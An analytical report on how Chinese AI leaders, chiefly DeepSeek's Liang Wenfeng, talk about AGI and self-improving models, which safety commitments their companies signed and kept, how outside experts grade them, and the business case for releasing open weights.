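Despite its title, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) gives English readers only selected questions and answers. It leaves out the opening talk, in which Liang sets out his path to AGI. In one question, an investor asks about catching up with something transcribed by software as "MILES" or "MIS", and with "Office". The translators explain the first as Miles, a DeepSeek training system. The words are more likely to be mistranscriptions of Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models, because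 the investor is talking about levels of ability to reach and another investor asks whether DeepSeek's next model would match "O4.7". If so, Liang thought DeepSeek was fairly certain to match Opus and called matching Mythos "only a goal".

There is some reason to think the transcript is genuine. Fan and Li (2026) of Bloomberg, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, cite people familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round that July, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors in the first. But a forgery could have frustrated him just as much, and Bloomberg had not verified the posts. The 52 remarks and the longer texts also agree on the main points, but they may all come from the same recording.

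#### His path to AGI

In the transcript, Liang compares AI to a staircase on which each step uses the ones below it.

| Step | What it adds | When |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | The base for everything that follows | Done |
| Chain of thought | The model reasons in writing before it answers | 2025 |
| Agents | The model carries out longer tasks with many stages | 2026 |
| Continual learning | The model goes on learning at work, as a person does | Next, but nobody has a method that works |
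| Self-iteration | The model can do everything people can, and develops its own successor | No date |
| Robots | AI does housework and looks after old people | Last |

Liang illustrates the missing step by comparing an AI to a new employee. After two months at a company, an employee knows what to do when the boss says to fetch Xiao Wang, but an AI has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him. Liang argues that current models already beat people when they have the full background to a problem, but that nobody can write down all the background to a job. An AI that could spend two months learning, as the employee did, could in his view replace everyone.

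At that point, Liang says, AI reaches what people call the singularity, usually imagined as a moment when machines start improving themselves too fast for humans to keep up. He thinks the name is wrong and expects a continuous process, perhaps quite a long one. When an investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point, Liang agreed but said that progress would be non-linear, because AI can speed up research into AI.

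Liang puts robots last to save effort. Building them now would take a lot of data and tedious human work, but after self-iteration the model could develop them itself. Eddie Wu's order is different because, in his account, AI has to learn from raw data about the physical world before it can surpass people.

DeepSeek has already started on a modest version of AI self-improvement. Liang said the first purpose of its next model was to help DeepSeek build the one after it sooner, and that many of his colleagues saw this as the fastest way to AGI. For now the AI works alongside people. When asked what he would want from an AGI that had no body, Liang said it should help him make the next version of the model, so for him self-improvement is close to the definition of AGI.

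A gradual singularity is safer than a sudden one in one respect, because if abilities grow in small steps, people may see a minor failure before a major one and have time to correct it. But a gradual process can still become very fast. Suppose DeepSeek took 12 months to develop one model, and each later model took half as long as the one before. The first four models would take 22 and a half months in total, and the fifth would take about three weeks. No step would be a sudden jump, but anyone who wanted a month to test each model would fall behind at the fifth.

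So much depends on who examines each version and whether that person can delay the next one. Liang describes no such check. The only constraint he mentions is a shortage of chips. He sees no limit yet to what larger models can do, and says DeepSeek lacks the computing power to build them. At the time, he was trying to buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price.

#### Did he discuss safety?

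The words *anquan* (safety or security), *shikong* (loss of control) and *duiqi* (alignment) do not appear in the longest transcript. Speech recognition might have missed a word or two, but it is unlikely to have missed a whole discussion.

Liang says the biggest risk is that members of his team will leave, and that the share options from the funding round have greatly reduced that risk. He sees basically no risk of failing to reach AGI as long as the team stays together. He calls hallucinations (false statements that models make with confidence) a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but does not prioritize.

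His favourite word is *kezhi* (克制), or restraint. He means that DeepSeek should charge moderate prices, share its models and not chase every user or line of business. He is not proposing to hold back the technology, though someone who read only a summary could easily think so. He says this kind of restraint makes the company more likely to achieve AGI.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (August 2026) also found that the dangers of AGI never came up, and suggests that Liang may be less worried than others about the consequences of the race. The transcript doesn't support that inference. The investors asked about chips, revenue, timing and staff, but not about harm, and a founder raising about $7 billion has little reason to bring it up himself.

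On the other hand, Liang had an unusually good opportunity to raise the subject. Before taking questions, he spoke at length about the company's purpose and its goodwill towards the world, and he described machines that could replace all workers, including his own researchers. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval, which helps explain why he is quiet in public. But this meeting was private. Most likely, danger is not a large part of how he explains DeepSeek to investors. He may still worry about it, and DeepSeek may work on it, without either coming up in that conversation.

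#### Chen Deli's warning in Wuzhen

In November 2025, six months before the investor meeting, a DeepSeek researcher spoke publicly about harm from AI at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where six celebrated Hangzhou technology companies shared a stage. The other five companies sent their founders, but Liang sent Chen Deli (陈德里), a senior researcher who also uses the name Victor Chen. Chen opened by saying that DeepSeek had pursued AGI since its founding and believed in open collaboration, according to Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*.

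He then described three successive roles for technology companies, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). For the next three to five years, people and AI would enjoy a "honeymoon period", and companies should be "evangelists" who spread the technology. In five to ten years, AI would begin to take jobs, and companies should be "whistle-blowers" who tell the public which jobs are at risk and which skills are losing value. In ten to twenty years, AI might replace so much human labour that it could destabilise society, and companies would have to act as "guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild the social order.

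Chen said he was not being alarmist. He argued that earlier machines were tools of human intelligence, whereas AI could become intelligent in its own right and might surpass people. He said it therefore might not create enough new jobs to replace those it destroyed. He was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible effect on society, according to Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*.

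The Future of Life Institute is generous in treating Chen's speech as a sign that DeepSeek's researchers are engaging more with existential risk. Like many people who fear loss of control, Chen thinks AI may become an independent intelligence greater than ours, but the consequence he draws from this is unemployment. Even the guardians' duty to keep people safe comes up in a passage about the collapse of the labour market. In the reported remarks, he doesn't discuss an AI that resists correction or one that helps somebody make a weapon.

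His timetable is also convenient for DeepSeek because it lets companies promote AI for up to five years before their duty to warn begins. Workers who need to retrain would benefit from an earlier warning. Chen himself did give the warning sooner than his timetable requires, during the honeymoon.

Chen appeared in Liang's place, but his opinion isn't necessarily Liang's. Both men expect AI to become able to do the work people do now. Chen said publicly that this could shake society, while Liang apparently described it to investors as a step on the staircase. The difference may be due to their audiences, or the two may disagree.

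### Yan Junjie of MiniMax

In a keynote called "Everyone's AI" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Yan said he expected AI to keep getting stronger. He did not think one company or a few would end up controlling it, and he gave several reasons.

One reason was that developers align their models to different goals. A company might want a reliable programmer, a warm conversational partner or a model with a vivid imagination. Yan said these choices reflect the developers' values, so different models would survive side by side. He also said that many AI systems now combine several models and tools, which reduces the advantage of having the single best model, and that open models were catching up with closed ones.

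He ended by saying that he expected companies and their users to achieve AGI together. He said it should belong to many companies and their users, not to a single organisation.

Yan used "align" in a slightly different sense from safety researchers. He was talking about which goals to choose, and he assumed the training would work. His argument is about variety in the market.

If Yan is right that many companies will have powerful AI, nobody could use it alone to dominate everyone else, which would remove one route to catastrophe. It would do less to prevent loss of control. If twenty companies developed AGI instead of one, any of them could make a serious mistake, and a careful company could not protect the world from the others' mistakes. It would also be harder for them all to reach agreement. Yan's keynote does not discuss these problems, but one speech is too little evidence to say that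 he has avoided the subject of severe harm, and MiniMax later signed the Seoul commitments.

### Is self-improving AI a goal or a danger?

Liang treats AI self-improvement as a goal. If the transcript is roughly accurate, he has built DeepSeek's research plan around it and expects the rest of AGI to become easy once a model can learn continually and work on its successor. The danger Chen describes in his speech comes from AI's effect on employment, not from self-improvement.

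Zhipu's leaders treat very advanced AI as both a goal and a danger. In his January letter, Tang made the autonomous evolution of models a research aim, similar to Liang's, and a few months earlier Zhang had supported a ban on superintelligence. These positions would be consistent if the company meant to build AGI and then stop. But a model that can improve itself is one of the most likely ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, so Zhipu would need to decide in advance where to stop and how to tell when it had reached that point. Zhang has said that the concept is too vague to put a date on, which suggests that this would be hard.

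Yan's 2025 keynote does not place him on either side. He welcomed AGI and wanted many people to own it, but he did not discuss what should happen when models begin to design other models.

The difference between Zhang and Liang would matter in practice if one of their models started doing most of the research for the next. Zhang has signed a statement that would require developers to wait for scientific agreement and public support before developing superintelligence. Liang told his investors that there would be no critical point, and a developer who expects none has no obvious time to pause and seek that agreement and support.

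## What have the companies promised in writing, and have they kept it?

Zhang Peng's signature on the superintelligence call does not bind Zhipu, but the companies have signed two sets of commitments in their own names. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, which came out of an international summit in May 2024, and all six companies signed a Chinese set in December 2024. The Seoul commitments are more demanding. Their easiest promise to check is publishing a safety framework, and none of the three Chinese signatories had done so by mid-2026. The Chinese commitments are vaguer, so it is harder to tell whether any company has broken them.

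### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu. The commitments have eight numbered clauses and cover only frontier AI. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI rules, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The first four clauses follow one another in order:

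- **Clause I:** the company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **Clause II:** it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close each model is.
- **Clause III:** it explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds.
- **Clause IV:** it sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It goes ahead only if the risk left over after safeguards is low enough. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

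Suppose a company decides that none of its models should be able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. It writes this down as a threshold and tests each new model against it. If a model fails, the company adds safeguards and tests it again. If the model still fails, the company doesn't release it, however much it cost to train.

The other four clauses cover how companies run this system. Companies promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to give named people the responsibility and resources to do this (VI). They also promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments (VII) and to explain what part outsiders play in checking them (VIII). In the opening paragraph, all the signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

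Each company sets its own thresholds, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. Clause VII also lets a company withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but says the company should still share them with trusted bodies, including its home government. Zhipu could therefore have told the Chinese government a lot about its testing that nobody else has seen, although that would not replace the published framework.

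#### When the Chinese companies joined

Sources seem to conflict on which Chinese companies signed. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) lists Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Both were right when they wrote. Singer's article came out on 28 January 2025, and more organisations joined the list on 7 February, according to the update log for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them that day as MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic, which brought the total to twenty.

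MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the list three days before their frameworks were due at the French summit, which began on 10 February. Zhipu had almost nine months to prepare its framework.

01.AI's signature is the strangest of the three because the company promised to take care with frontier models at about the time it stopped making them. But the promise also covers systems that a company deploys, and some of the models 01.AI now adapts for its clients may well count as frontier AI.

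Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed the commitments. Singer reports that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but he doesn't say which ones. There is no evidence here that any of the three refused, and DeepSeek was little known at the time.

### The Chinese industry commitments

China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works under the guidance of the industry ministry, published its own safety commitments in December 2024. The first seventeen signatories included Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek, 01.AI and MiniMax. The last three are easy to miss in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), which translates the companies' registered names and lists them as "DeepQuest", "Zero One Everything" and "Shanghai Xiyu".

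The signatories promised to set up safety teams under a named leader, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and do research on frontier safety. The tests include red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two share many ideas and some identical wording. The texts differ most in what happens when a test goes badly.

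| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Chinese commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Throughout a model's life, including before release | Throughout a model's life, with red-teaming before each release or update |
| Thresholds | Levels of severe risk that would be intolerable, with examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
| If the risk is too high | Hold the model back or stop developing it | Have a process for reducing risk; no promise to hold a model back |
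| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Information on safety measures, abilities, limits and risks; no deadline |
| Open release | No specific clause; companies protect weights they have not released | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" |
| Data and infrastructure | Cybersecurity and protection against insiders, mainly for unreleased weights | Two of the six promises |
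| Outside checks | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain the role of outsiders | General "oversight of all stakeholders" |
| Cooperation abroad | Work towards sharing information; fit thresholds to international agreements | No specific promise until July 2025 |

The company in the nerve-agent example would have more freedom under the Chinese text. It would have to test the model and have a procedure for dealing with the result. But it could set its baseline wherever it thought realistic and release the model after taking whatever measures it considered suitable, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its promise.

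The Chinese text is ahead of the Seoul text on open release. The Seoul text was written mostly for companies that keep their weights private, whereas many of the Chinese signatories release theirs openly. The Chinese text uses the weak word "appropriate", but it at least acknowledges that releasing weights calls for some precaution.

#### The July 2025 revision

The government-affiliated research institute that serves as the alliance's secretariat presented a new version of the commitments on 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. It came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The English title changed from "Safety Commitments" to "Security and Safety Commitments Framework". The Chinese title still used the single word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", and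 the new English title includes both meanings.

The revision added a seventh promise, on international cooperation. Signatories agree to take part in global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of finding, measuring and reducing risks. The promise also covers public education and narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, so a company could fulfil much of it without discussing catastrophic risk with anyone.

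The sixth promise, on frontier research, also changed. It now committed companies to studying how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to preventing misuse in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. The new wording is stronger than anything on misuse in the first version.

But the July revision also dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements". In December 2024 the companies had promised to assess these in AI agents and robots, in a list that also included bias and discrimination. The phrase was the closest either version came to mentioning loss of control. So although the revision strengthened the commitments on misuse, it slightly weakened them on loss of control, at least on paper.

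#### Did DeepSeek drop out?

Zhang and colleagues report that five companies that had not signed in December 2024 signed the new version. DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers commentary on CnAISDA.

There is little evidence that DeepSeek had turned against the commitments. The July text can also be read as a plan for further work, which the original signatories did not need to sign right away. That same month, DeepSeek and other companies reportedly disclosed how they were carrying out the December promises, which a company abandoning them would be unlikely to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) even lists DeepSeek, along with Zhipu and Alibaba, as a signatory of the July version.

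DeepSeek signed the first version, but it is unclear whether it ever signed the second. The company has not publicly explained its absence in July 2025.

### Who has published a safety framework?

All three Chinese signatories missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that none had published one since. In all, eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish one.

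*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, covers the twelve companies that published such policies. The eight missing companies are Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, IBM, Samsung, France's Mistral, the American start-up Inflection AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Counting IBM and Samsung as missing may be a little unfair, since METR (2025) noted that both had published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments.

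All three Chinese signatories therefore failed, compared with five of the seventeen others, or three if the IBM and Samsung documents count. That is a worse record, though three companies are too few to generalise much about China. Mistral is the closest match to Zhipu. It develops frontier models, often releases their weights, signed on the same day and has not published a framework either.

Zhipu has since come closer than MiniMax or 01.AI to keeping its Seoul promise. Later in 2026 it co-wrote a risk-management guide for open-weight models with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is written for developers in general and the wider open-weight community. Three of the contributors are from Zhipu, so the company evidently has staff who know what a framework should contain. To keep its promise,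 Zhipu would still need to say which thresholds apply to its own GLM models, who tests those models, and who can stop a release.

Zhipu and MiniMax also had to describe their risks to investors before they listed in Hong Kong, but a listing prospectus is not a substitute for a safety framework. Its risk section warns buyers about what could reduce the value of their shares. It should cover misuse of a model that could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers, but it need not say which test result would stop the company from releasing a model. The section might also leave out a large harm to other people if that harm cost the company nothing.

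A company without a framework may still test its models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication (whether a model can copy itself to other machines) and hacking ability. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek did not release the results. They also cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

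Chinese companies may also feel less need to write their own rules, because the state already requires providers of public chatbots to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But those assessments deal mainly with content, discrimination and data, so a model could pass them all and still have dangerous capabilities in biology.

#### Western companies are weakening their frameworks

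Most of the leading Western signatories did publish safety commitments, but several have since weakened them. In a February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do.

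The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. But clause IV makes no exception for competition, so a company that released a model above its own threshold because a rival had done so would break the commitment, even if it had announced that policy in advance.

These retreats make the Western record less impressive than the number of documents suggests. But outsiders can at least see them. Anyone can compare Anthropic's old policy with its new one, for example, while nobody outside Zhipu can tell whether its standards have risen or fallen since 2024.

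### How outside experts grade the Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gives Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud a D- and DeepSeek an F. It does not cover Baidu, MiniMax or 01.AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using public evidence collected up to 3 June and a survey of the companies. Each category grade averages the experts' grades, and the overall grade averages the six category grades. For comparison, the table also includes Mistral and the top-ranked company, Anthropic.

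| Category | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D- | B+ |
| **Overall** | **D-** | **D-** | **F** | **F** | **C+** |

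Zhipu and DeepSeek both fell from the D they had received in the previous edition, in December 2025. Alibaba's grade did not change. The top four companies are all American, but so is Elon Musk's xAI, which also got an F this time.

The safety frameworks category is the most relevant to the promises. None of the three Chinese companies had a framework to grade. Zhipu and Alibaba earned a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, one of their December 2024 promises. DeepSeek and Mistral had little in this category beyond signatures on general commitments, and both got an F. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

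Reviewers considered Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three to answer the survey. They credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to behave in ways their developers did not intend, which counts towards its promise of transparency. The institute still advised all three companies to publish a full framework, and described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

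The grades measure what companies reveal at least as much as what they do. An F for risk assessment could mean that a company ran no tests for dangerous abilities or that it ran them without telling anyone, as DeepSeek may have done. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that companies control what they disclose. It also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits.

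The institute is not neutral either. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed the institute's own superintelligence statement, so Zhang Peng's signature counts in Zhipu's favour. The effect can't be large, because Alibaba got the same D for information sharing without its chief executive's signature. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Zhipu's overall score of 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 are too close to rank one above the other. Anthropic's 2.66 is much too far above both for one indicator to explain the gap.

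### Is a signature worth anything?

A sceptic could say that signing put no burden on these companies. They chose their own thresholds or, in the Chinese companies' case, published none. 01.AI signed while it was giving up frontier training. Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline and still went public eleven months later. If a company can gain goodwill by signing at the summit and face no consequences afterwards, its signature is little evidence of how it will behave when a profitable model fails a test.

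The usual reply is that a written promise gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Because of the Seoul text, critics can say that Zhipu was late and ask for a particular document that it agreed to produce by a particular date. Otherwise they would have only their own opinion of what a careful company should publish, and Zhipu could disagree.

The Seoul commitments also seem to have changed companies' behaviour somewhat. Twelve of the twenty signatories published frameworks, at least nine of them after the first few companies had provided examples. Some would have published one even without the commitments. Zhang and colleagues add that such frameworks have since influenced binding rules in the European Union, California and New York.

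Voluntary promises have turned into rules in China before. Singer points out that working groups of the same industry alliance made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs one of the alliance's texts may therefore be seeing its future obligations early, so it has reason both to take the text seriously and to keep the wording loose.

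The sceptic has the stronger argument about the past, at least for the Chinese signatories of the Seoul text, because signing was a poor predictor of whether they would publish a framework. The reply is more convincing about what others should do next, but a standard is useful only if somebody applies it. Investors, large customers or the two governments that announced the commitments could ask Zhipu and MiniMax for the missing frameworks. They would find the Chinese text much harder to apply, since they would first have to argue about what a "realistic" baseline is.

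Judging companies only by their promises also favors those that promise less. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI can be accused of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek cannot, because they never made them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators test frontier models for catastrophic risks and require every frontier developer to maintain a policy with thresholds and planned safeguards. Such a requirement would also cover companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments.

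## Why do they favour open weights, and does business explain it?

Business explains most of what these leaders have argued about open weights. Robin Li of Baidu defended closed models while his company was among the leaders in China, and announced open ones soon after DeepSeek upstaged it. Joe Tsai urged Europe to build on open models in October 2026, but less than six weeks later Alibaba did not release the weights of its new flagship model. The position of DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is the hardest to explain this way. He also gives commercial reasons, but they make sense only for a company that is content to charge less than it could.

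### Robin Li's reversal

In April 2024 Chinese media published remarks in which Li told Baidu staff that closed models' lead would last. On 16 April he said at Baidu's developer conference in Shenzhen that open models would fall further and further behind. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that July he called open source an "IQ tax", Chinese slang for what people pay when they don't think a purchase through. He said a rational buyer should always choose a closed model.

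Li gave several reasons over the year for preferring closed models. Open-source software improves because outsiders read the code and contribute fixes, but outsiders who download a model's weights can adapt only their own copy and lack the data and computing power to improve the original. A company with a very large closed model can also use it to train smaller ones, which Li said beat open models of the same size and so cost less to run for the same quality. Finally, customers of a commercial model share its machines, while a company that runs its own copy pays for chips that sit idle much of the day.

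The point about idle chips is weaker than it looks, because it concerns who runs a model, not who may download it. A cloud company can rent out an open model to thousands of customers on shared machines, as Baidu's cloud did with other firms' models.

Li's view suited Baidu's position at the time, because the company had an early lead and a product to sell, and stood to gain little by giving that product to its competitors. Ernie Bot had passed 100 million users by the end of 2023, by Baidu's count, and was adding to revenue by February 2024. Baidu charged a subscription for the best version.

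In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower price. Li had predicted that open models would be worse and more expensive to run, and R1 was an obvious counterexample. Baidu was also in commercial trouble. Lim wrote on 12 February that its early lead was under threat and that Apple was considering Alibaba instead, having reportedly struggled to make Baidu's model work on iPhones. Over the next two days, Baidu announced that it would make Ernie Bot free in April and release the Ernie 4.5 models openly from 30 June.

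Li explained the decision on an earnings call on 18 February, saying DeepSeek had taught Baidu that opening the best models greatly helps adoption because people are curious and try them. He also put the decision down to confidence in Baidu's technology.

In 2024 Li was telling buyers which kind of model served them better, and in 2025 he was telling investors how a seller could reach more people. He could believe both that closed models are better products and that open ones spread faster. But he could no longer say that a rational buyer should always choose a closed model, since Baidu was about to offer an open one.

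It is reasonable to change one's mind after a prediction fails, so the timing doesn't prove that Li was insincere in either year. Baidu's November 2025 launch of its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, without open weights is more awkward for him, because the lesson he had drawn from DeepSeek was about opening the *best* models.

### Liang Wenfeng's economics of openness

Liang was arguing for openness before DeepSeek became famous. In his July 2024 interview with 暗涌, he said that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects a company only temporarily, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He described open source as more cultural than commercial, said it helped attract talented people, and promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed source.

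His fuller argument comes from the unconfirmed transcript of the May 2026 investor meeting, though *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek said the content was genuine.

Liang thinks AI is different from other software, where giving a product away has usually hurt companies, because of its size. He said a software firm whose market was worth a few billion dollars a year might be left with a few hundred million, or only tens of millions, once the product was free. He suggested, as an example, that AI might end up as a tenth of humanity's GDP. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so a tenth would be over $11 trillion, and a company with 1% of that would take in over $110 billion.

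From this he concluded that no company could keep AI to itself. In Huxiu's text, he says that anyone who tried would meet a great deal of resistance and that others would find ways to stop them. He says a company therefore needs some mechanism that limits its own gains, and is more likely to succeed with one.

Even if the market is too big for one firm to own, it doesn't follow that DeepSeek should share its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell closed models in the same enormous market, and none of them has it to itself. Liang also needs to show that DeepSeek loses little by sharing, and he has an argument for that.

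#### Why sharing is cheap only at low margins

DeepSeek sets its prices so that new servers pay for themselves in about ten months. Liang compared this with the three or five years over which accountants spread the cost of a server. A server that lasts five years would earn back its price six times, which matches the "six times" profit he describes elsewhere in the transcript, while one that lasts three years would earn it back 3.6 times. However, one of the six only covers the purchase price, and DeepSeek must also pay for electricity, staff and research.

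Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can charge others to use the same model. Suppose DeepSeek spends 1 yuan on hardware to answer a batch of questions and charges 6 yuan. A competitor that spends 8 yuan on hardware for the same work would lose money matching that price. To undercut DeepSeek without a loss, it would need to get its costs below 6 yuan.

| DeepSeek charges | Host with costs of 3 | Host with costs of 8 | Host with costs of 20 |
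|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Can undercut | Cannot | Cannot |
| 12 | Can undercut | Can undercut | Cannot |
| 100 | Can undercut | Can undercut | Can undercut |

Liang said openness would hurt DeepSeek if it wanted a hundredfold return, because an outside host with twenty times DeepSeek's costs could still charge less. He thought hosts could not make a profit if DeepSeek sought a sixfold return. He estimated that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times DeepSeek's because they lacked its engineering improvements.

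So openness costs DeepSeek nothing only as long as its markup is smaller than its efficiency advantage. That markup need not be small by ordinary standards. One investor at the meeting commented on screen that a ten-month payback was too profitable, and Liang agreed there was room to cut prices.

His other remarks on pricing are harder to reconcile with this. He said demand at current prices is inelastic, meaning that customers would use about as much if the price doubled, so DeepSeek's income would nearly double. That may be true of customers' total use, but with open weights they don't have to buy from DeepSeek. If DeepSeek doubled its price, the host in the table with costs of 8 could take some of its customers. Releasing the weights therefore limits what DeepSeek can charge, which is close to the mechanism Liang said a company needs.

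The efficiency advantage might also shrink. Liang expected it to last because he thought small start-ups could not match DeepSeek's engineering and big companies would find the work hard to organise. In the remarks collected by "elsewhere", he calls openness a "sweet point" for a firm of DeepSeek's size. But Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* reports that on 20 October 2026 DeepSeek also gave away DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. If DeepInfer lets a host cut its costs from 8 to 5, the host can undercut a price of 6. A company concerned only with protecting its income would have released the model and kept DeepInfer.

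Gao Xi, a DeepSeek research engineer, gave a reason for the release at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November. He said that AI developers are competing against time rather than each other, and that when AGI arrives, nobody will care which firm built it. He was speaking as an engineer, and Liang may not put it so strongly, but the argument resembles Liang's claim that he cares more about whether AGI succeeds than about DeepSeek's share of it.

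#### What DeepSeek gets in return

Openness also helps DeepSeek keep its staff, and Liang calls a stable staff the company's one core interest. He told investors that people cheered in the company's chat group when DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been. He said releasing a model gives employees the same sense of achievement. In 腾讯科技's version of his remarks, he adds that helping others had not hurt DeepSeek so far and might even have benefited it.

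DeepSeek forgoes some income by releasing open weights, but it gains loyalty from researchers whom richer companies would like to hire. This is a business reason, though a different one from selling cloud services, and it works only if the researchers believe in openness.

Liang contrasted this with Zhipu's openness, which he said feels forced. The remark is unfair about Zhipu's early years, because the company was offering models for download by 2022, before DeepSeek existed.

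### Joe Tsai's case for Europe

Tsai made his argument on 7 October 2026 at Wave by Vento, a technology and investment event in Turin. He told founders and investors that open source was "the only way to go" for a Europe that wanted to be independent in AI (Constantin, 2026, *Joe Tsai*).

He said no country wants to rely completely on another's technology, because a change of government or circumstances could end the supply. He said Europe should therefore build its own data centres, run open models in them and train those models on data from its factories. According to a Bloomberg account relayed by IT之家, he also said that China emphasises open models to encourage global adoption, and that America's closed labs had stopped publishing papers because they didn't want to share.

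Tsai also gave a more idealistic reason. He compared open AI to a top university that admits students from all over the world and gives them financial aid, and said Chinese companies had made a philosophical choice, according to The Paper (澎湃新闻).

The argument about supply is sound but limited. If a German manufacturer has downloaded a model, neither Washington nor Beijing can take it back. The manufacturer can also keep its data in-house, which matters to customers who don't want to send trade secrets to a Chinese company. But it still depends on someone else for the next model, unless Europe learns to train its own.

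#### How Alibaba earns money from free models

Alibaba can afford to give models away. Tsai said in Turin that its shopping business supplied about $25 billion a year in free cash flow to fund AI. Free weights also brought developers to Qwen, and Alibaba earns money when some of them run the models on its cloud. According to a Reuters story relayed by 凤凰网, until 2026 developers paid for hosting when they ran an open Qwen model on Alibaba Cloud, but mostly paid Alibaba nothing when they ran it in a private data centre.

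Alibaba's AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the quarter it reported in November 2026, or 49% of its cloud division's recurring revenue from outside customers, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026). Eddie Wu told investors on the results call that he was keeping to a target of $100 billion in outside cloud revenue in 2030, with a margin above 20%.

Tsai told Europeans to use their own data centres, which would send some of this business elsewhere. That is slight evidence against the idea that he was only selling cloud services. But European firms wary of a Chinese cloud were never likely to become large customers of one, and Alibaba benefits more from a European industry that builds on Qwen than from one that builds on Claude or GPT.

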